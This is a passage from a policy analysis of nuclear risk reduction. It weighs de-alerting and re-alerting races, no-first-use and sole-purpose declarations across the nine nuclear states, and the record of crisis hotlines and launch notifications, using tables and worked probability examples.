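Pakistan still stores its warheads separately from its missiles, but China and India now deploy a few, about 5 and 6 per cent of their arsenals respectively. Submarines probably explain much of the Indian change, since a crew on patrol cannot fetch warheads from a depot. China's new early-warning system gives it a reason to deploy more, because early warning is of little use if missiles have no warheads on them. The agreement between India and Pakistan that the surveyed experts valued highly would cover only land-based weapons, so it would not stop warheads from being deployed at sea.

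### The race to re-alert

The main objection to de-alerting is that it could start a race in a crisis. Suppose two states have both de-alerted and one secretly begins to prepare its missiles. For a time it can fire while its rival cannot. The length of that window is:

first mover's window = rival's detection delay + rival's re-alerting time − first mover's re-alerting time

If both sides need 24 hours to re-alert their missiles and the rival notices after 6, the first mover is ready 6 hours before the rival. The missiles' half-hour flight shortens this window slightly, because they have to land before the rival can fire.

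| Rival's detection delay | Rival's re-alerting time | First mover's re-alerting time | First mover's window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 6 hours |
| 1 hour | 24 hours | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| 6 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours | 18 hours |
| 6 hours | 72 hours | 24 hours | 54 hours |
| 48 hours | 24 hours | 14 days | None: the rival is ready 11 days earlier |

If two states need the same time to re-alert, the one that starts first has a window in which only its forces are ready, and that window lasts as long as its rival took to notice. Lengthening both re-alerting times equally does not shorten the window, but it leaves more time to notice the preparations and talk. Unequal times are worse, since a state that can re-alert in a third of its rival's time has a window even if the rival notices at once.

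A six-hour lead would gain the first mover little if its missiles carry single warheads, but could gain it a great deal if they carry several. Suppose each side has 400 silo missiles with the safety switches set, and enough teams to match Blair's schedule. When the slower side's first 80 missiles become ready, the first mover has 320. If each missile carries one warhead and attacking a silo takes two, those 320 missiles can threaten only 160 of the rival's 400 silos. If each carries three, the first mover can target every silo and keep 160 warheads in reserve.

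President Obama's officials rejected lower alert rates in 2010 because an adversary might attack before re-alerting was complete. In 1998, the British government accepted days of notice to fire for its submarine at sea but refused to keep submarines in port or store their warheads ashore. It argued that sending a submarine out during a crisis would risk escalation, and that separating the warheads could force ministers into earlier and hastier decisions.

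### How well the replies hold up

Kristensen and McKinzie call the re-alerting race a straw man, partly because one could happen today. American and Russian plans already provide for sending more submarines to sea, loading bombers and dispersing missile trucks in a crisis. Kristensen and McKinzie also argue that a race lasting three months would be much safer than one lasting three hours. Their first point is weaker than their second, because a race today would begin with about 2,000 warheads ready to launch. Neither side could briefly find itself with nothing to fire, as either could if both had fully de-alerted. Karas also warns that lengthening the time needed to start a nuclear war might make conventional war look safer, or tempt a state to seize territory before its opponent could make credible nuclear threats.

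Exempting survivable forces from de-alerting deals with the race more directly. Moving first helps a country only if it can destroy the forces its rival would retaliate with. Kristensen and McKinzie considered an extreme case in which both countries took every missile off alert and one launched a surprise attack. They estimated that 88 American silo warheads would survive a Russian attack and 37 Russian silo warheads would survive an American one. Those 37 could cause upwards of 115 million casualties if they struck American cities. The American figure assumes that Russian missiles are much less accurate than American ones. If they were equally accurate, only about 16 of today's 400 American silo missiles would survive, and the argument would depend more on submarines.

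Submarines at sea do not need to be ready to fire, because their crews can prepare the missiles while hidden. Even if this takes a day, an attacker gains nothing from the delay. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear De-Alerting Panel at the United Nations*, Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel from a research centre of the Russian General Staff, concluded that Russia and the United States could both lower alert levels a long way without making a crisis less stable. But Russia has fewer submarines at sea to rely on. Kristensen and McKinzie assumed it had only two on alert patrol in 2012.

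Staggered delays also help, with the longest on the weapons best suited to destroying silos and the shortest on weapons that can only retaliate. In the last row of the table, the first mover's silo-killing missiles need 14 days because their warheads are in storage, while the rival's submarines need one day. The rival could fail to notice the preparations for 12 days and still be ready first. This works only if both sides accept the long delays, including on silo missiles, which Russia relies on more than the United States does.

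Monitoring shortens the delay in detecting that a rival has begun to re-alert. When both sides need equal time to re-alert, that delay is the first mover's entire head start. But a government can switch monitoring off, as Russia showed when it suspended its participation in New START. In a crisis, a state might take a sudden loss of sensors as proof that its rival had started to re-alert. Sensors would also raise false alarms, because crews enter silos and flip the switches for routine maintenance. These would be much less dangerous than false reports of incoming missiles, because leaders would have hours to investigate.

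Karas tested the main options against several standards, including visibility to the rival, cost, the survival of each side's forces and equal re-alerting times, and found that none convincingly met them all. He wrote most of the study in 1998, when Russia had hundreds of multiple-warhead missiles in silos and the two sides' forces were badly unbalanced. He accepted that the result depends on how many surviving warheads a state thinks it needs. A state satisfied with a few hundred at sea can tolerate unequal re-alerting times on land.

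### Carnegie's escalation forecasts

How soon a race would begin also matters. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) offers some evidence from three one-day workshops held in 2024 on American crises with North Korea, Russia and China. Thirty-six nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters completed the exercise.

Each workshop considered four hypothetical crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance that a crisis would escalate through these steps: 100 more deaths, an adversary putting its nuclear forces on alert, the adversary using a nuclear weapon in the region, the US using one, and a nuclear attack on a US state. They could also add routes that skipped steps.

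The estimates implied a 40 to 45 per cent chance that fewer than 100 people have died by the time an adversary alerts its forces. This result was similar in all three workshops, but most other results varied between them. For one crisis involving China, participants' estimates of the probability of an attack on a US state differed by twenty orders of magnitude.

The researchers also calculated how much the chance of such an attack would fall if the probability of one step fell by 1 per cent. Steps after the first nuclear use scored highest, but participants struggled to think of practical ways to prevent them. Going straight from the opening crisis to a nuclear alert scored relatively high, and the researchers suggest that early alerting deserves more attention. However, the score mostly measures how many of the imagined routes to disaster pass through a step, and does not show that alerting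 causes the later steps. Participants thought a state might alert its forces to protect them, to coerce an opponent or to impress its own public. If a state alerted its forces because it feared a disarming attack, stopping the alert would not remove that fear.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. Some participants struggled with conditional probabilities, and because only the steps in sequence were compulsory, the design may have favoured step-by-step escalation. Each workshop covered a different rival, so their results are not directly comparable. The exercise also concerned alerting in a crisis, not the peacetime alert level, so it did not test de-alerting. It does suggest that a race to re-alert could begin early, perhaps before a crisis had killed a hundred people. That would be a problem for de-alerting if forces could be re-alerted quickly, but if re-alerting took weeks, diplomats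 would have most of that time to stop the race.

### Detection, exposure and intrusion in the middle case

In the middle case, AI would probably shorten detection delays. Preparing 400 silo missiles on Blair's schedule would require 80 teams to drive across the missile fields at once. Software that checked every satellite image as it arrived could notice this far sooner than a small group of analysts. If the detection delay fell from six hours to one, the window between equally slow states would shrink by the same amount. The software could also make it cheaper to verify that silos and depots were quiet in peacetime.

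It would be dangerous if only one side became better at detecting re-alerting. Suppose both states need 24 hours to re-alert, but one would notice its rival's preparations after one hour and the other only after 12. The better-informed state could then get a 12-hour head start, while its rival could get only one hour. Joint sensors that report to both capitals at the same time would prevent this, as long as both sides trusted the data.

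Better surveillance would also make it harder to hide the forces that de-alerted states rely on. Missile trucks are easiest to find and follow as they leave garrison to pick up warheads, and submarines as they leave port. If AI let a rival track trucks after they dispersed, a state that kept its trucks empty in garrison could not safely return them to alert in a crisis. It would then have a reason to keep them armed and moving all the time. The sensors that verify de-alerting could add to this exposure, so monitors should watch trucks only in garrison.

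The protection against intrusion does not depend on the balance of surveillance. An open circuit in a silo blocks a launch signal whether it comes from a hacker, a rogue officer, faulty software or an AI system acting against its operators. Blair thought in the 2000s that the rule requiring two people to approve a launch might not be enough in an age of cyberattack. With a physical barrier, an intruder who might otherwise have launched missiles within minutes would also have to send people to the silos. The barrier would not stop an intruder from deceiving leaders into re-alerting or from blocking a genuine order to retaliate.

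### Judgement by weapon type

American silo missiles are the best candidates for de-alerting because each carries one warhead, a rival can check the silos, and the safety switches already exist. Submarines would preserve the country's ability to retaliate while crews returned the missiles to alert. Setting the switches to block launch would mainly add protection against unauthorized launch, and against a president who reversed a promise not to launch under attack. The United States could do this within days without an agreement, and could keep some missiles on alert at first if it worried about a race to re-alert.

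Some Russian silo missiles carry several warheads, so they matter more to the United States. But Russia would give up more by de-alerting them and would have good reason to demand something in return. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, suggests in *The End of New START* that each country remove a percentage of its missiles from prompt launch. That is more realistic than asking Russia to take every silo missile off alert.

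Missile trucks on patrol should keep their warheads, since hiding protects the trucks from attack. For trucks in garrison, the case for storing warheads separately depends on whether the state could arm and disperse the trucks before an attack. Kristensen and McKinzie estimated in 2012 that only 15 to 20 per cent of Russia's truck-mounted missiles could launch within minutes, so much of that force was already close to de-alerted. China and Pakistan would gain from keeping their present low alert, provided they spread their warheads among several well-protected stores instead of a few depots that one small attack could destroy.

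Submarines at sea can accept a launch delay of a day or more with little loss. Global Zero proposes a delay of 24 to 72 hours for American submarines, and Britain has set a precedent. Rivals could not verify the change, so its value lies in preventing an unauthorized or hasty launch by the state's own forces. Submarines in port are a poor place for de-alerted warheads because an attacker could destroy several boats with a few weapons.

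Bombers in the United States and Russia are already off alert and should stay that way. Putting them back on alert would give leaders little that submarines don't already provide, and bomber crews can load weapons in a crisis, although doing so would send a visible signal.

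## No-first-use and sole-purpose declarations

Unlike de-alerting, a declaration changes only what a state has said, not the weapons themselves. A president could issue one tomorrow without moving a warhead, and a successor could withdraw it just as quickly. The main dispute is whether a statement so easy to make and withdraw can make nuclear war less likely.

### What the two declarations mean

No first use limits when a state may use nuclear weapons, while a sole-purpose declaration states only why it has them. *Sole Purpose Is Not No First Use* (Panda and Narang, 2021) compares a sole-purpose declaration to a woman saying she owns a car only to drive to work. She could still drive it to a hospital in an emergency, whereas no first use would be a promise never to do so.

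A no-first-use pledge is ambiguous too, because it does not settle whether launch under attack counts as first use. A state that launched on a false alarm would break its pledge while believing it had kept it. The pledge therefore does little to prevent inadvertent use unless the state also gives up launch under attack.

Sole-purpose declarations vary more than no-first-use declarations, and Panda and Narang examine three possible wordings for the United States. The table compares these with strict no first use and with India's qualified version. The sole-purpose rows are interpretations, since a statement of purpose doesn't formally forbid anything.

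| Wording | Could the state strike a rival that is about to launch? | Could it answer a biological or large conventional attack? | Could it answer a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear forces? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No first use, no exceptions | No | No | No |
| No first use, India's version | No | Biological or chemical only | No |
| Sole purpose is to deter, and if necessary retaliate against, nuclear attack | Probably not | No | Probably not |
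| Sole purpose is to deter nuclear attack | Possibly | No | Arguable |
| Sole purpose is to deter significant strategic attack, including nuclear attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Panda and Narang use a hypothetical North Korean crisis to show how the declarations differ. North Korea starts moving warheads to its missile launch areas, and American and South Korean intelligence officers conclude that Kim Jong Un is preparing a nuclear attack. The US president's advisers say nuclear weapons would destroy more of the launchers than conventional ones. Under no first use, the president has to rely on conventional weapons or wait. If the declared sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack, the president could threaten a nuclear strike and arguably carry one out. The wording Joe Biden favoured before he became president adds retaliation to that purpose, which leaves very little room for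 a first strike. Lawyers could argue only about whether North Korea "uses" a weapon when it launches or when the warhead explodes.

Panda and Narang prefer the simple wording because it would reassure allies. But it would give Kim little reason to wait, because he too would know that the president might strike first. Einhorn (2021), a former State Department official, objects similarly to flexible wordings, which he thinks combine incompatible aims.

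### How a declaration could lower the risk

A leader who expects a nuclear attack has a reason to fire first, because his strike would destroy some of the rival's weapons. Suppose he thinks a nuclear war would do 100 units of damage to his country if the rival fired first and 80 if he did. If he waits and the rival never fires, there is no damage. Firing first therefore lowers the expected damage only if he thinks the chance of a rival attack is above 80 per cent. If his own weapons were so exposed that firing first would hold the damage to 50 units, the threshold would fall to 50 per cent. A pledge from the rival helps by lowering the leader's estimate of the chance of attack.

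A declaration can also change the declaring state's own plans. American planners have long had to provide for "damage limitation", or destroying as many of an opponent's nuclear weapons as possible. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that this requirement has inflated American and Russian arsenals and gives Russia or China a reason to launch sooner in a crisis. A president who meant to keep a no-first-use pledge could drop the requirement.

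Mount (2024) argues in *No First Use Can Still Help to Reduce US-China Nuclear Risks* that the United States would find it easier to practise no first use than to announce it. He suggests that a president could order that the force's size and readiness not depend on striking an opponent's weapons first, rule out nuclear replies to certain non-nuclear attacks, or prohibit using a nuclear weapon wherever a conventional one would do the job. Allies and Congress would notice these changes less than a public pledge and so resist them less, but quiet changes would also do little to calm a rival.

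### Where the nine nuclear-armed states stand

| State | Declared policy on using nuclear weapons first |
|---|---|
| China | Never, under any circumstances |
| India | Never, except after a major biological or chemical attack |
| Russia | Possible after a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty or territory, among other conditions |
| United States | Possible in extreme circumstances, including non-nuclear strategic attacks on itself or its allies |
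| France | Possible in extreme circumstances, to defend vital interests that it does not define precisely |
| United Kingdom | Possible in extreme circumstances of self-defence, including the defence of NATO allies |
| Pakistan | No pledge, and it relies on the threat of first use to offset India's larger conventional forces |
| North Korea | A 2022 law allows first use, including against an attack that it judges imminent |
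| Israel | None, since it does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons |

China pledged not to use nuclear weapons first on the day of its first nuclear test, 16 October 1964. In its *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs invited the United States, Russia, Britain and France to turn the pledge into a treaty or a joint political statement. Each party would promise never to use nuclear weapons first against another party. The treaty would last indefinitely and allow no reservations, but a party could withdraw if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests.

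The published elements of the proposed no-first-use treaty include no inspections and no notice period for withdrawal, so a government could legally leave during the kind of crisis the treaty is meant for. The treaty would also protect only its parties. The United States could not use nuclear weapons first against China to defend Japan, but China's promise not to attack Japan with them would still rest on its own declaration until governments negotiated another treaty. Alberque (2025), a former NATO arms control official, objects that the proposal leaves out the nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The European Council on Foreign Relations notes that critics consider the idea, which China repeated in a 2025 white paper, unenforceable and possibly counterproductive.

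American officials doubt China's no-first-use pledge. In 2020, the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that he could drive a truck through the policy. China once kept its warheads in central storage, which made the pledge more credible because it slowed any attack and made the force easier to destroy. Its move toward launch under attack weakens that signal, and Mount points out that the Pentagon also thinks China probably wants low-yield warheads for limited strikes. It would be odd for a government to want such warheads if it still believed, as Chinese leaders long did, that nobody can control a nuclear war. None of this proves that Beijing plans to break its promise.

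India's 2003 doctrine allows nuclear retaliation for a major chemical or biological attack on India or on its forces anywhere. Panda and Narang therefore deny that it was ever a real no-first-use policy. Doubts about the pledge grew in 2019, when defence minister Rajnath Singh became the most senior Indian official to question it publicly, according to Panda in *India's rethink on 'no first use' nuclear policy*.

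The Soviet Union promised no first use in 1982, and Russia dropped the promise in 1993. Russia's doctrine of November 2024 allows nuclear use after a conventional attack that critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus, whereas the previous version required a threat to the state's existence. The doctrine still allows nuclear use in response to attacks on facilities that Russia needs in order to retaliate, and now also allows it on reliable warning of a massive air attack, including by drones, that crosses the border. Ukraine's 2025 strikes on bomber bases arguably met the condition about facilities, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which suggests that threatening declarations can be as poor a guide to behaviour as restrained ones.

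The United States has come close to a declaration several times. President Obama's officials considered no first use in 2010 but worried about a North Korean invasion, and cabinet members blocked a last attempt in 2016. Biden campaigned on sole purpose, but his 2022 Nuclear Posture Review rejected both declarations, citing the non-nuclear weapons that rivals were building. Mount adds that allies had lobbied strongly against no first use. The review kept the goal of moving toward sole purpose.

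The Trump administration has not taken up that goal. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he planned no formal posture review and thought the 2018 declaratory policy "very good" (*US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026). In August he and the head of Strategic Command confirmed that the policy would not change. Plans may still change substantially, however. A shift from damage limitation toward limited strikes would give Russia and China less reason to fear a disarming attack, but more reason to expect American first use in a regional war. According to *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026), the officials gave little indication whether any new tactical weapons would be for first use or retaliation.

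### Allies, conventional attack and biological attack

Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who supports no first use, has argued that vague nuclear threats create a commitment trap. A president who hints at a nuclear response to a chemical attack may feel bound to carry it out, because backing down would make other American threats less credible. Such threats deter some attacks, but they also make nuclear use more likely if an attack still happens.

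Sagan's argument is stronger if the option of first use is nearly worthless, and many experts think it is. Panda and Narang see few realistic situations in which the United States would consider first use. Mount thinks that most American defence officials regard it as virtually unthinkable and that a president would take large risks to avoid it. A pledge would also be an obstacle to an impulsive president, who can order a launch on his own authority.

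US allies worry about the few situations in which first use might still matter. Japan wants the United States to keep the threat of nuclear first use against a large conventional attack by China. North Korea can now hit American cities, and both Japan and South Korea fear that the United States might abandon them to protect itself. Dodge and Payne (2024), in *No First Use*, argue that a no-first-use policy would deepen these fears and encourage allies to build their own nuclear weapons. They quote William Perry, a former US defence secretary, who warned that allies will provide their own deterrent if Washington judges deterrence only by American standards. The Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) also recommends keeping the option of first use.

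Some opponents think first use could work militarily. Mount cites Colby, who argued in 2018, while out of government, that a limited nuclear explosion over an invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait would be better than letting China take the island.

This case depends on China believing that the United States would start a nuclear war with a state that can destroy American cities. That was doubtful in 2018, and it becomes more doubtful as China's arsenal grows. Colby himself said in August 2026 that neither country will be able to "absolutely dominate" the other. So the threat that reassures Japan may be another promise that adversaries don't fully believe. But Japan and South Korea will decide whether to build nuclear weapons based on their own fears, and a badly prepared pledge could do real harm by leading one of them to do so.

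Biological attack is the hardest case for an unqualified pledge, since a well-designed pathogen could kill as many people as a nuclear weapon. A nuclear threat is still poorly suited to deterring one, because investigators might need weeks to show that an outbreak was deliberate and longer to identify the attacker. By then, a conventional war would be a more plausible response. In 2017, James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment suggested a compromise under which the United States would use nuclear weapons only against threats to its own existence or that of its allies or partners. This would cover a catastrophic pandemic weapon and an invasion of South Korea, but not a nerve gas attack on a military base.

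### Whether a promise nobody believes is worth nothing

Talmadge, Narang and Michelini (2024), in *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, studied how adversaries saw the Soviet, Chinese and Indian no-first-use pledges. They found that adversaries believe a pledge only if relations are already fairly good, or if the pledging state's military cannot use nuclear weapons first against them. Both conditions are rare. A University of Oslo seminar notice puts the argument more bluntly, stating that a pledge that rivals believe is almost by definition unnecessary.

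The finding rests on only three pledges, but it fits what American officials say about China, and it should lower expectations for a declaration alone. The evidence doesn't show, however, that a pledge is worthless if it isn't believed.

Few leaders are certain that a rival is lying. Suppose the leader with exposed weapons, who fires first if he puts the chance of attack above 50 per cent, now puts it at 55. His rival then makes a pledge that the leader thinks has a one in five chance of being sincere. If a sincere pledge rules out an attack, his estimate falls to 44 per cent and he waits. If he thinks the chance of sincerity is one in twenty, his estimate falls only to 52 per cent and he still fires. At one in five, the pledge changes his decision only if his starting estimate is between 50 and 62.5 per cent. This range is narrow, so the benefit is probably small, but it would matter in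 the most dangerous crises.

A pledge can also restrain the state that makes it, whether or not its rivals believe the pledge. If a government would keep its promise four times out of five in situations where it would otherwise have fired first, the promise removes four-fifths of the risk that this government starts a nuclear war.

Opponents of a US pledge often say both that adversaries would not believe it and that it would embolden them to attack. To the extent that the first claim is true, the second is weaker, because an adversary who expects the United States to break its word is still deterred. The objection about allies still holds, because they have to plan for the chance that the United States keeps the pledge, while adversaries have to plan for the chance that it doesn't. If both put the chance of keeping it at 70 per cent, the adversary sees a 30 per cent chance of nuclear attack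 in circumstances where the pledge rules it out, while the ally sees a 70 per cent chance of fighting without nuclear help.

A pledge could make matters worse if a government withdrew it during a crisis, because a rival might take the withdrawal as a sign that an attack was coming. Mount reports that many American experts worry about this.

### Attacks on nuclear forces without nuclear weapons

In the middle case, no state can reliably disarm another, but AI may help conventional missiles, drones and cyberattacks damage nuclear forces. A state that kept its no-first-use promise could not respond to such attacks with nuclear weapons, even as its deterrent shrank.

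Suppose a state has 100 launchers and thinks it needs at least 20 to deter its enemy. If conventional attacks destroy a tenth of the remaining launchers each day, the force falls below 20 on day 16. If better targeting raises the daily loss to a fifth, that happens on day 8. A state with 1,000 launchers would fall below 20 on day 38 at the lower rate and day 18 at the higher one. The larger state therefore has more than twice as long to negotiate an end to the war before its leaders must either break their promise or lose their deterrent. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, notes that small nuclear states have an incentive to use their weapons early and massively before they lose them.

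Kimball warns that AI-targeted autonomous weapons could hit nuclear infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation. He says India launched such an attack on Pakistan in 2025 but gives no evidence that AI chose the targets. Pakistan, which has not made a no-first-use pledge, did not use nuclear weapons, but the fighting lasted only days and left most of its force intact.

Attacks on command systems may strain a pledge sooner than attacks on launchers, because one successful attack could cut leaders off from every weapon at once. Russia's doctrine and North Korea's law allow a nuclear response to such attacks, and the 2018 US review lists them among the non-nuclear strategic attacks that might justify one. China's pledge rules out a nuclear response, but a US congressional commission on nuclear strategy concluded in 2023 that Chinese policy probably allows a nuclear strike if a non-nuclear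 attack threatens the viability of China's nuclear forces or their command. That is an American judgement about secret Chinese planning, so it deserves some caution. Leaders would probably keep a pledge after losing one radar or finding an intruder in one network, but probably not if they believed they were about to lose the ability to retaliate.

Destroying an AI data centre should be less dangerous than attacking nuclear forces, because it leaves the victim's missiles and submarines intact. But if the data centre also processed warning data or helped to hide the submarines, the attack would look like preparation for a disarming strike. Leaders might also see the loss as a threat to their country's survival if they thought the attacker meant to leave them permanently behind in AI. Mount says American experts already doubt that China's no-first-use pledge would hold after attacks on major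 military or civilian assets of national importance, and the largest data centres may become such assets. Governments could reduce the danger by keeping nuclear warning and command systems off commercial computing sites.

A state could rewrite its pledge with an exception for non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear forces. That would be more honest than an absolute pledge it doesn't expect to keep, and would warn opponents not to attack those forces. But the exception would be hard to limit. Some missile trucks can carry either kind of warhead, many radars serve both conventional and nuclear missions, and software planted for spying can look like software planted for sabotage. A conventional war would give the state grounds to set its pledge aside within days. If China adopted this exception, its policy would move much closer to Russia's.

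A better option would be to keep the pledge as it is and add a mutual promise not to attack nuclear forces or their command systems by any means. India and Pakistan set a limited precedent in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, such as reactors and enrichment plants. A promise between the United States and China would restrict conventional war plans, because the United States would have to spare some Chinese missile bases and radars it would otherwise want to hit. The two governments could start with targets that have no conventional role, such as silos and dedicated command bunkers. Neither could verify that the other had stayed out of its networks.

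### Force changes that rivals can see

If rivals believe a pledge mainly when the state could not easily break it, changes to its nuclear forces matter more than the pledge's wording. The best example was China's practice of storing warheads centrally, apart from its missiles. Loading warheads into its roughly 300 new silos would remove much of the credibility this storage gave its no-first-use pledge.

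The United States can't make itself incapable of first use, because its submarine missiles are accurate enough to destroy silos, but it could make first use slower and less attractive. Critics of a pledge alone have mentioned separating the warheads from land-based missiles or scrapping those missiles, though the military objects that this could make the force easier to destroy. Setting the safety switches in the silos would be a smaller and quicker step, and leaving each missile with a single warhead would cost nothing.

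Allies need to see different changes. Mount recommends conventional forces that can hold off an attack until help arrives, so that a president never has to choose between nuclear use and surrender. In the middle case, long-range conventional missiles guided by AI could defend Taiwan or South Korea without nuclear first use, but they could also hunt Chinese and North Korean launchers, which would give those states less reason to hold their fire. Air defences, sea mines and short-range anti-ship missiles would reassure allies with much less of this effect.

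The United States should therefore change its forces first and make a declaration afterwards, if at all. Allies would hear a pledge made today before the conventional forces meant to replace the nuclear threat were in place, and the next president could easily withdraw it. Building those forces would take years, but a president who then wanted to reverse the policy would have to rebuild the nuclear options where rivals could see it happening.

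## Crisis hotlines

A government can use a hotline to explain a single missile launch or troop movement while its rival is still trying to understand it, whereas it announces its intentions in a no-first-use pledge years before a crisis. Talking takes little effort and commits a leader to little, which is both the appeal of hotlines and their main weakness. A leader planning an attack can lie, and one who would rather not talk can leave the call unanswered.

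### What a message has to get through

A hotline message can help only under five conditions. It must reach someone who can act on it, so each end needs staff and translators on duty day and night and a quick way to find the leader. The recipients must be able to tell that it really comes from the other government. The equipment must keep working through cyberattacks, jamming and perhaps nuclear explosions. The leader who reads the message needs some reason to believe it, and someone has to reply.

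If each of the five steps works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works only 59 per cent of the time. A single weak step also limits the whole line. If four steps always work but the other side answers only three calls in ten, the line works three times in ten, and better satellites or stronger encryption would not improve it.

Getting the receiver to believe a message is the hardest step to engineer. Suppose a leader sees one missile approaching, thinks an accident and an attack equally likely, and then receives a message saying that the launch was a mistake. A government that had fired by mistake would certainly send that message. If an attacker would also send it half the time, the leader should now put the chance of an accident at 67 per cent. If an attacker would send it only one time in ten, because it would alert the target to the missile, the chance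 is 91 per cent. The sender can make the message more believable by including facts that the receiver's own radars can check, such as the number of missiles and where they will land.

### The Cuban missile crisis and the Washington-Moscow line

Thomas Schelling, an American strategist, suggested a direct link between Washington and Moscow in 1958, but the two governments did not build one until the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had shown how slowly they communicated. The best collection of evidence on such links is *Call Me, Maybe?* (2023), a short study by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their donations. It recounts how the Soviet embassy sent telegrams to Moscow through a Western Union messenger, and how one diplomat remembered praying that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl. A long letter from Nikita Khrushchev took about half a day to reach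 President John F. Kennedy in full, and Khrushchev once broadcast his reply on Radio Moscow because diplomatic channels were too slow.

The line opened on 30 August 1963, ten weeks after the two governments signed the agreement. It was a teleprinter link, though it is often imagined as a red telephone. Text reduces the risk of mishearing and gives translators time. Operators tested the line every hour by exchanging harmless passages, often from literature. Early versions were fragile, and in 1965 a Finnish farmer cut the cable with his plough. The two sides moved to satellites in 1971, and added fax in 1984 and email in 2008.

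The line was first used seriously during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours in June 1967, and the United States has declassified all the messages. Founders Pledge coded 86 per cent of them as attempts to manage the crisis, 5 per cent as threats and the rest as mixed or unclear, which fits a total of 21 messages with one threat. The line worked well after Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty by mistake. President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that the American warplanes heading for the area were going only to help the ship, and Soviet commanders could watch the planes and see that this was true.

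Later uses were less successful. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used the line to demand that the Soviet Union withdraw from Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited Soviet troops in. The reply arrived quickly and Carter did not doubt who had sent it, but he said publicly that it was false.

In November 1983 some Soviet officials apparently thought a NATO exercise, Able Archer, might be cover for a real attack. Nobody is known to have used the hotline. This may be only weak evidence against hotlines, because American leaders did not know at the time that Moscow was alarmed and so had no reason to call. On 28 December 1984 the Soviet Union reportedly used the hotline to warn that it had fired a missile by mistake. The missile seemed to be heading for Hamburg but crashed in Finland. This would be close to an ideal use of a hotline, but the evidence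 for it is thin.

### Calls that nobody took

The United States and China set up a hotline between their presidents in 1997. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane, which had to land on the Chinese island of Hainan. American officials tried repeatedly to reach China's leaders over the hotline but got no response. Diplomats still settled the dispute in 11 days. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy for President Biden, later complained that such hotlines had "just rung, kind of endlessly in empty rooms."

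On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but Beijing refused. China's defence ministry said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The request had got through, so better equipment would not have helped.

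Two explanations are common. One is that Chinese officers are not allowed to speak to foreigners until party leaders have agreed on a position, which takes time. The other is that Beijing thinks safety measures encourage American ships and aircraft to operate close to its coast, and so prefers to leave some danger in place. Authorising duty officers in advance to give simple factual answers would remedy the first problem. At a workshop reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026), former Pentagon official David Helvey said hotlines depend partly on such prior authority. Without it, he argued, even the most resilient military link will fail if one side hesitates to respond.

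A deliberate refusal to answer is harder to fix, because a government that stays silent to show its anger would weaken that signal by picking up the phone. A commenter on the Founders Pledge study argued that ordinary contacts between mid-level officials help more in such a freeze, since those officials can quietly explain what a president meant by a public remark.

Senior operations officers in India and Pakistan have had a direct link since 1971, but the two countries have used it unevenly. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, and Pakistan prepared to retaliate. According to Founders Pledge, the two countries reportedly did not use their hotline, and India publicly acknowledged the mistake only two days later. In May 2025, on the fourth day of their conflict, Pakistan's operations chief called his Indian counterpart over the link, and the two agreed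 to stop firing that afternoon. American officials and others were pressing both governments to stop, so the officers may have been settling the terms of a ceasefire that their leaders had already decided to accept.

### Launch notifications and the risk reduction centres

Governments can also announce missile launches in advance. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres, offices in Washington and Moscow that exchange standard messages around the clock. A 1988 agreement requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range land-based or submarine-launched ballistic missile, and to state the launch and impact areas.

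| Pair of states | Notice of missile launches | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | Since 1988, long-range ballistic missiles | Shorter-range missiles |
| Russia and China | Since 2009, some ballistic missiles and space rockets | Shorter-range missiles |
| India and Pakistan | Since 2005, tests of ballistic missiles | Cruise missiles, such as the one India fired in 2022 |
| United States and China | No standing agreement | China gave some notice of a test over the Pacific in 2024 |

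The centres also carried arms control notifications. Under New START the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 in about twelve years, or five or six a day. Russia stopped sending these in 2023 but said it would keep to the 1988 agreement on launches. The routine traffic was also useful because staff who use a channel several times a day know the equipment, and a message on it does not look like an emergency.

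In November 2024 Russia used the channel to notify the United States about 30 minutes before it first fired its nuclear-capable Oreshnik missile at Ukraine, although the 1988 agreement does not cover missiles of that range.

A launch notice also has to reach the right person. Norway had told Russia weeks in advance about the scientific rocket that set off the alarm of January 1995, but the information never reached the radar crews. Software could now compare every detected launch with a list of announced ones within seconds. An attacker might try to disguise its first missile as an announced test, but one missile on a published course could not do much damage to a nuclear force, and a second would reveal the attack.

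Notifications do not require a leader's attention, or trust in anything that radar cannot confirm. A notification agreement between the United States and China would fill the most important gap in the table. Analysts hope the Shenzhen dialogue will produce modest steps of this kind.

### Whether hotlines change outcomes

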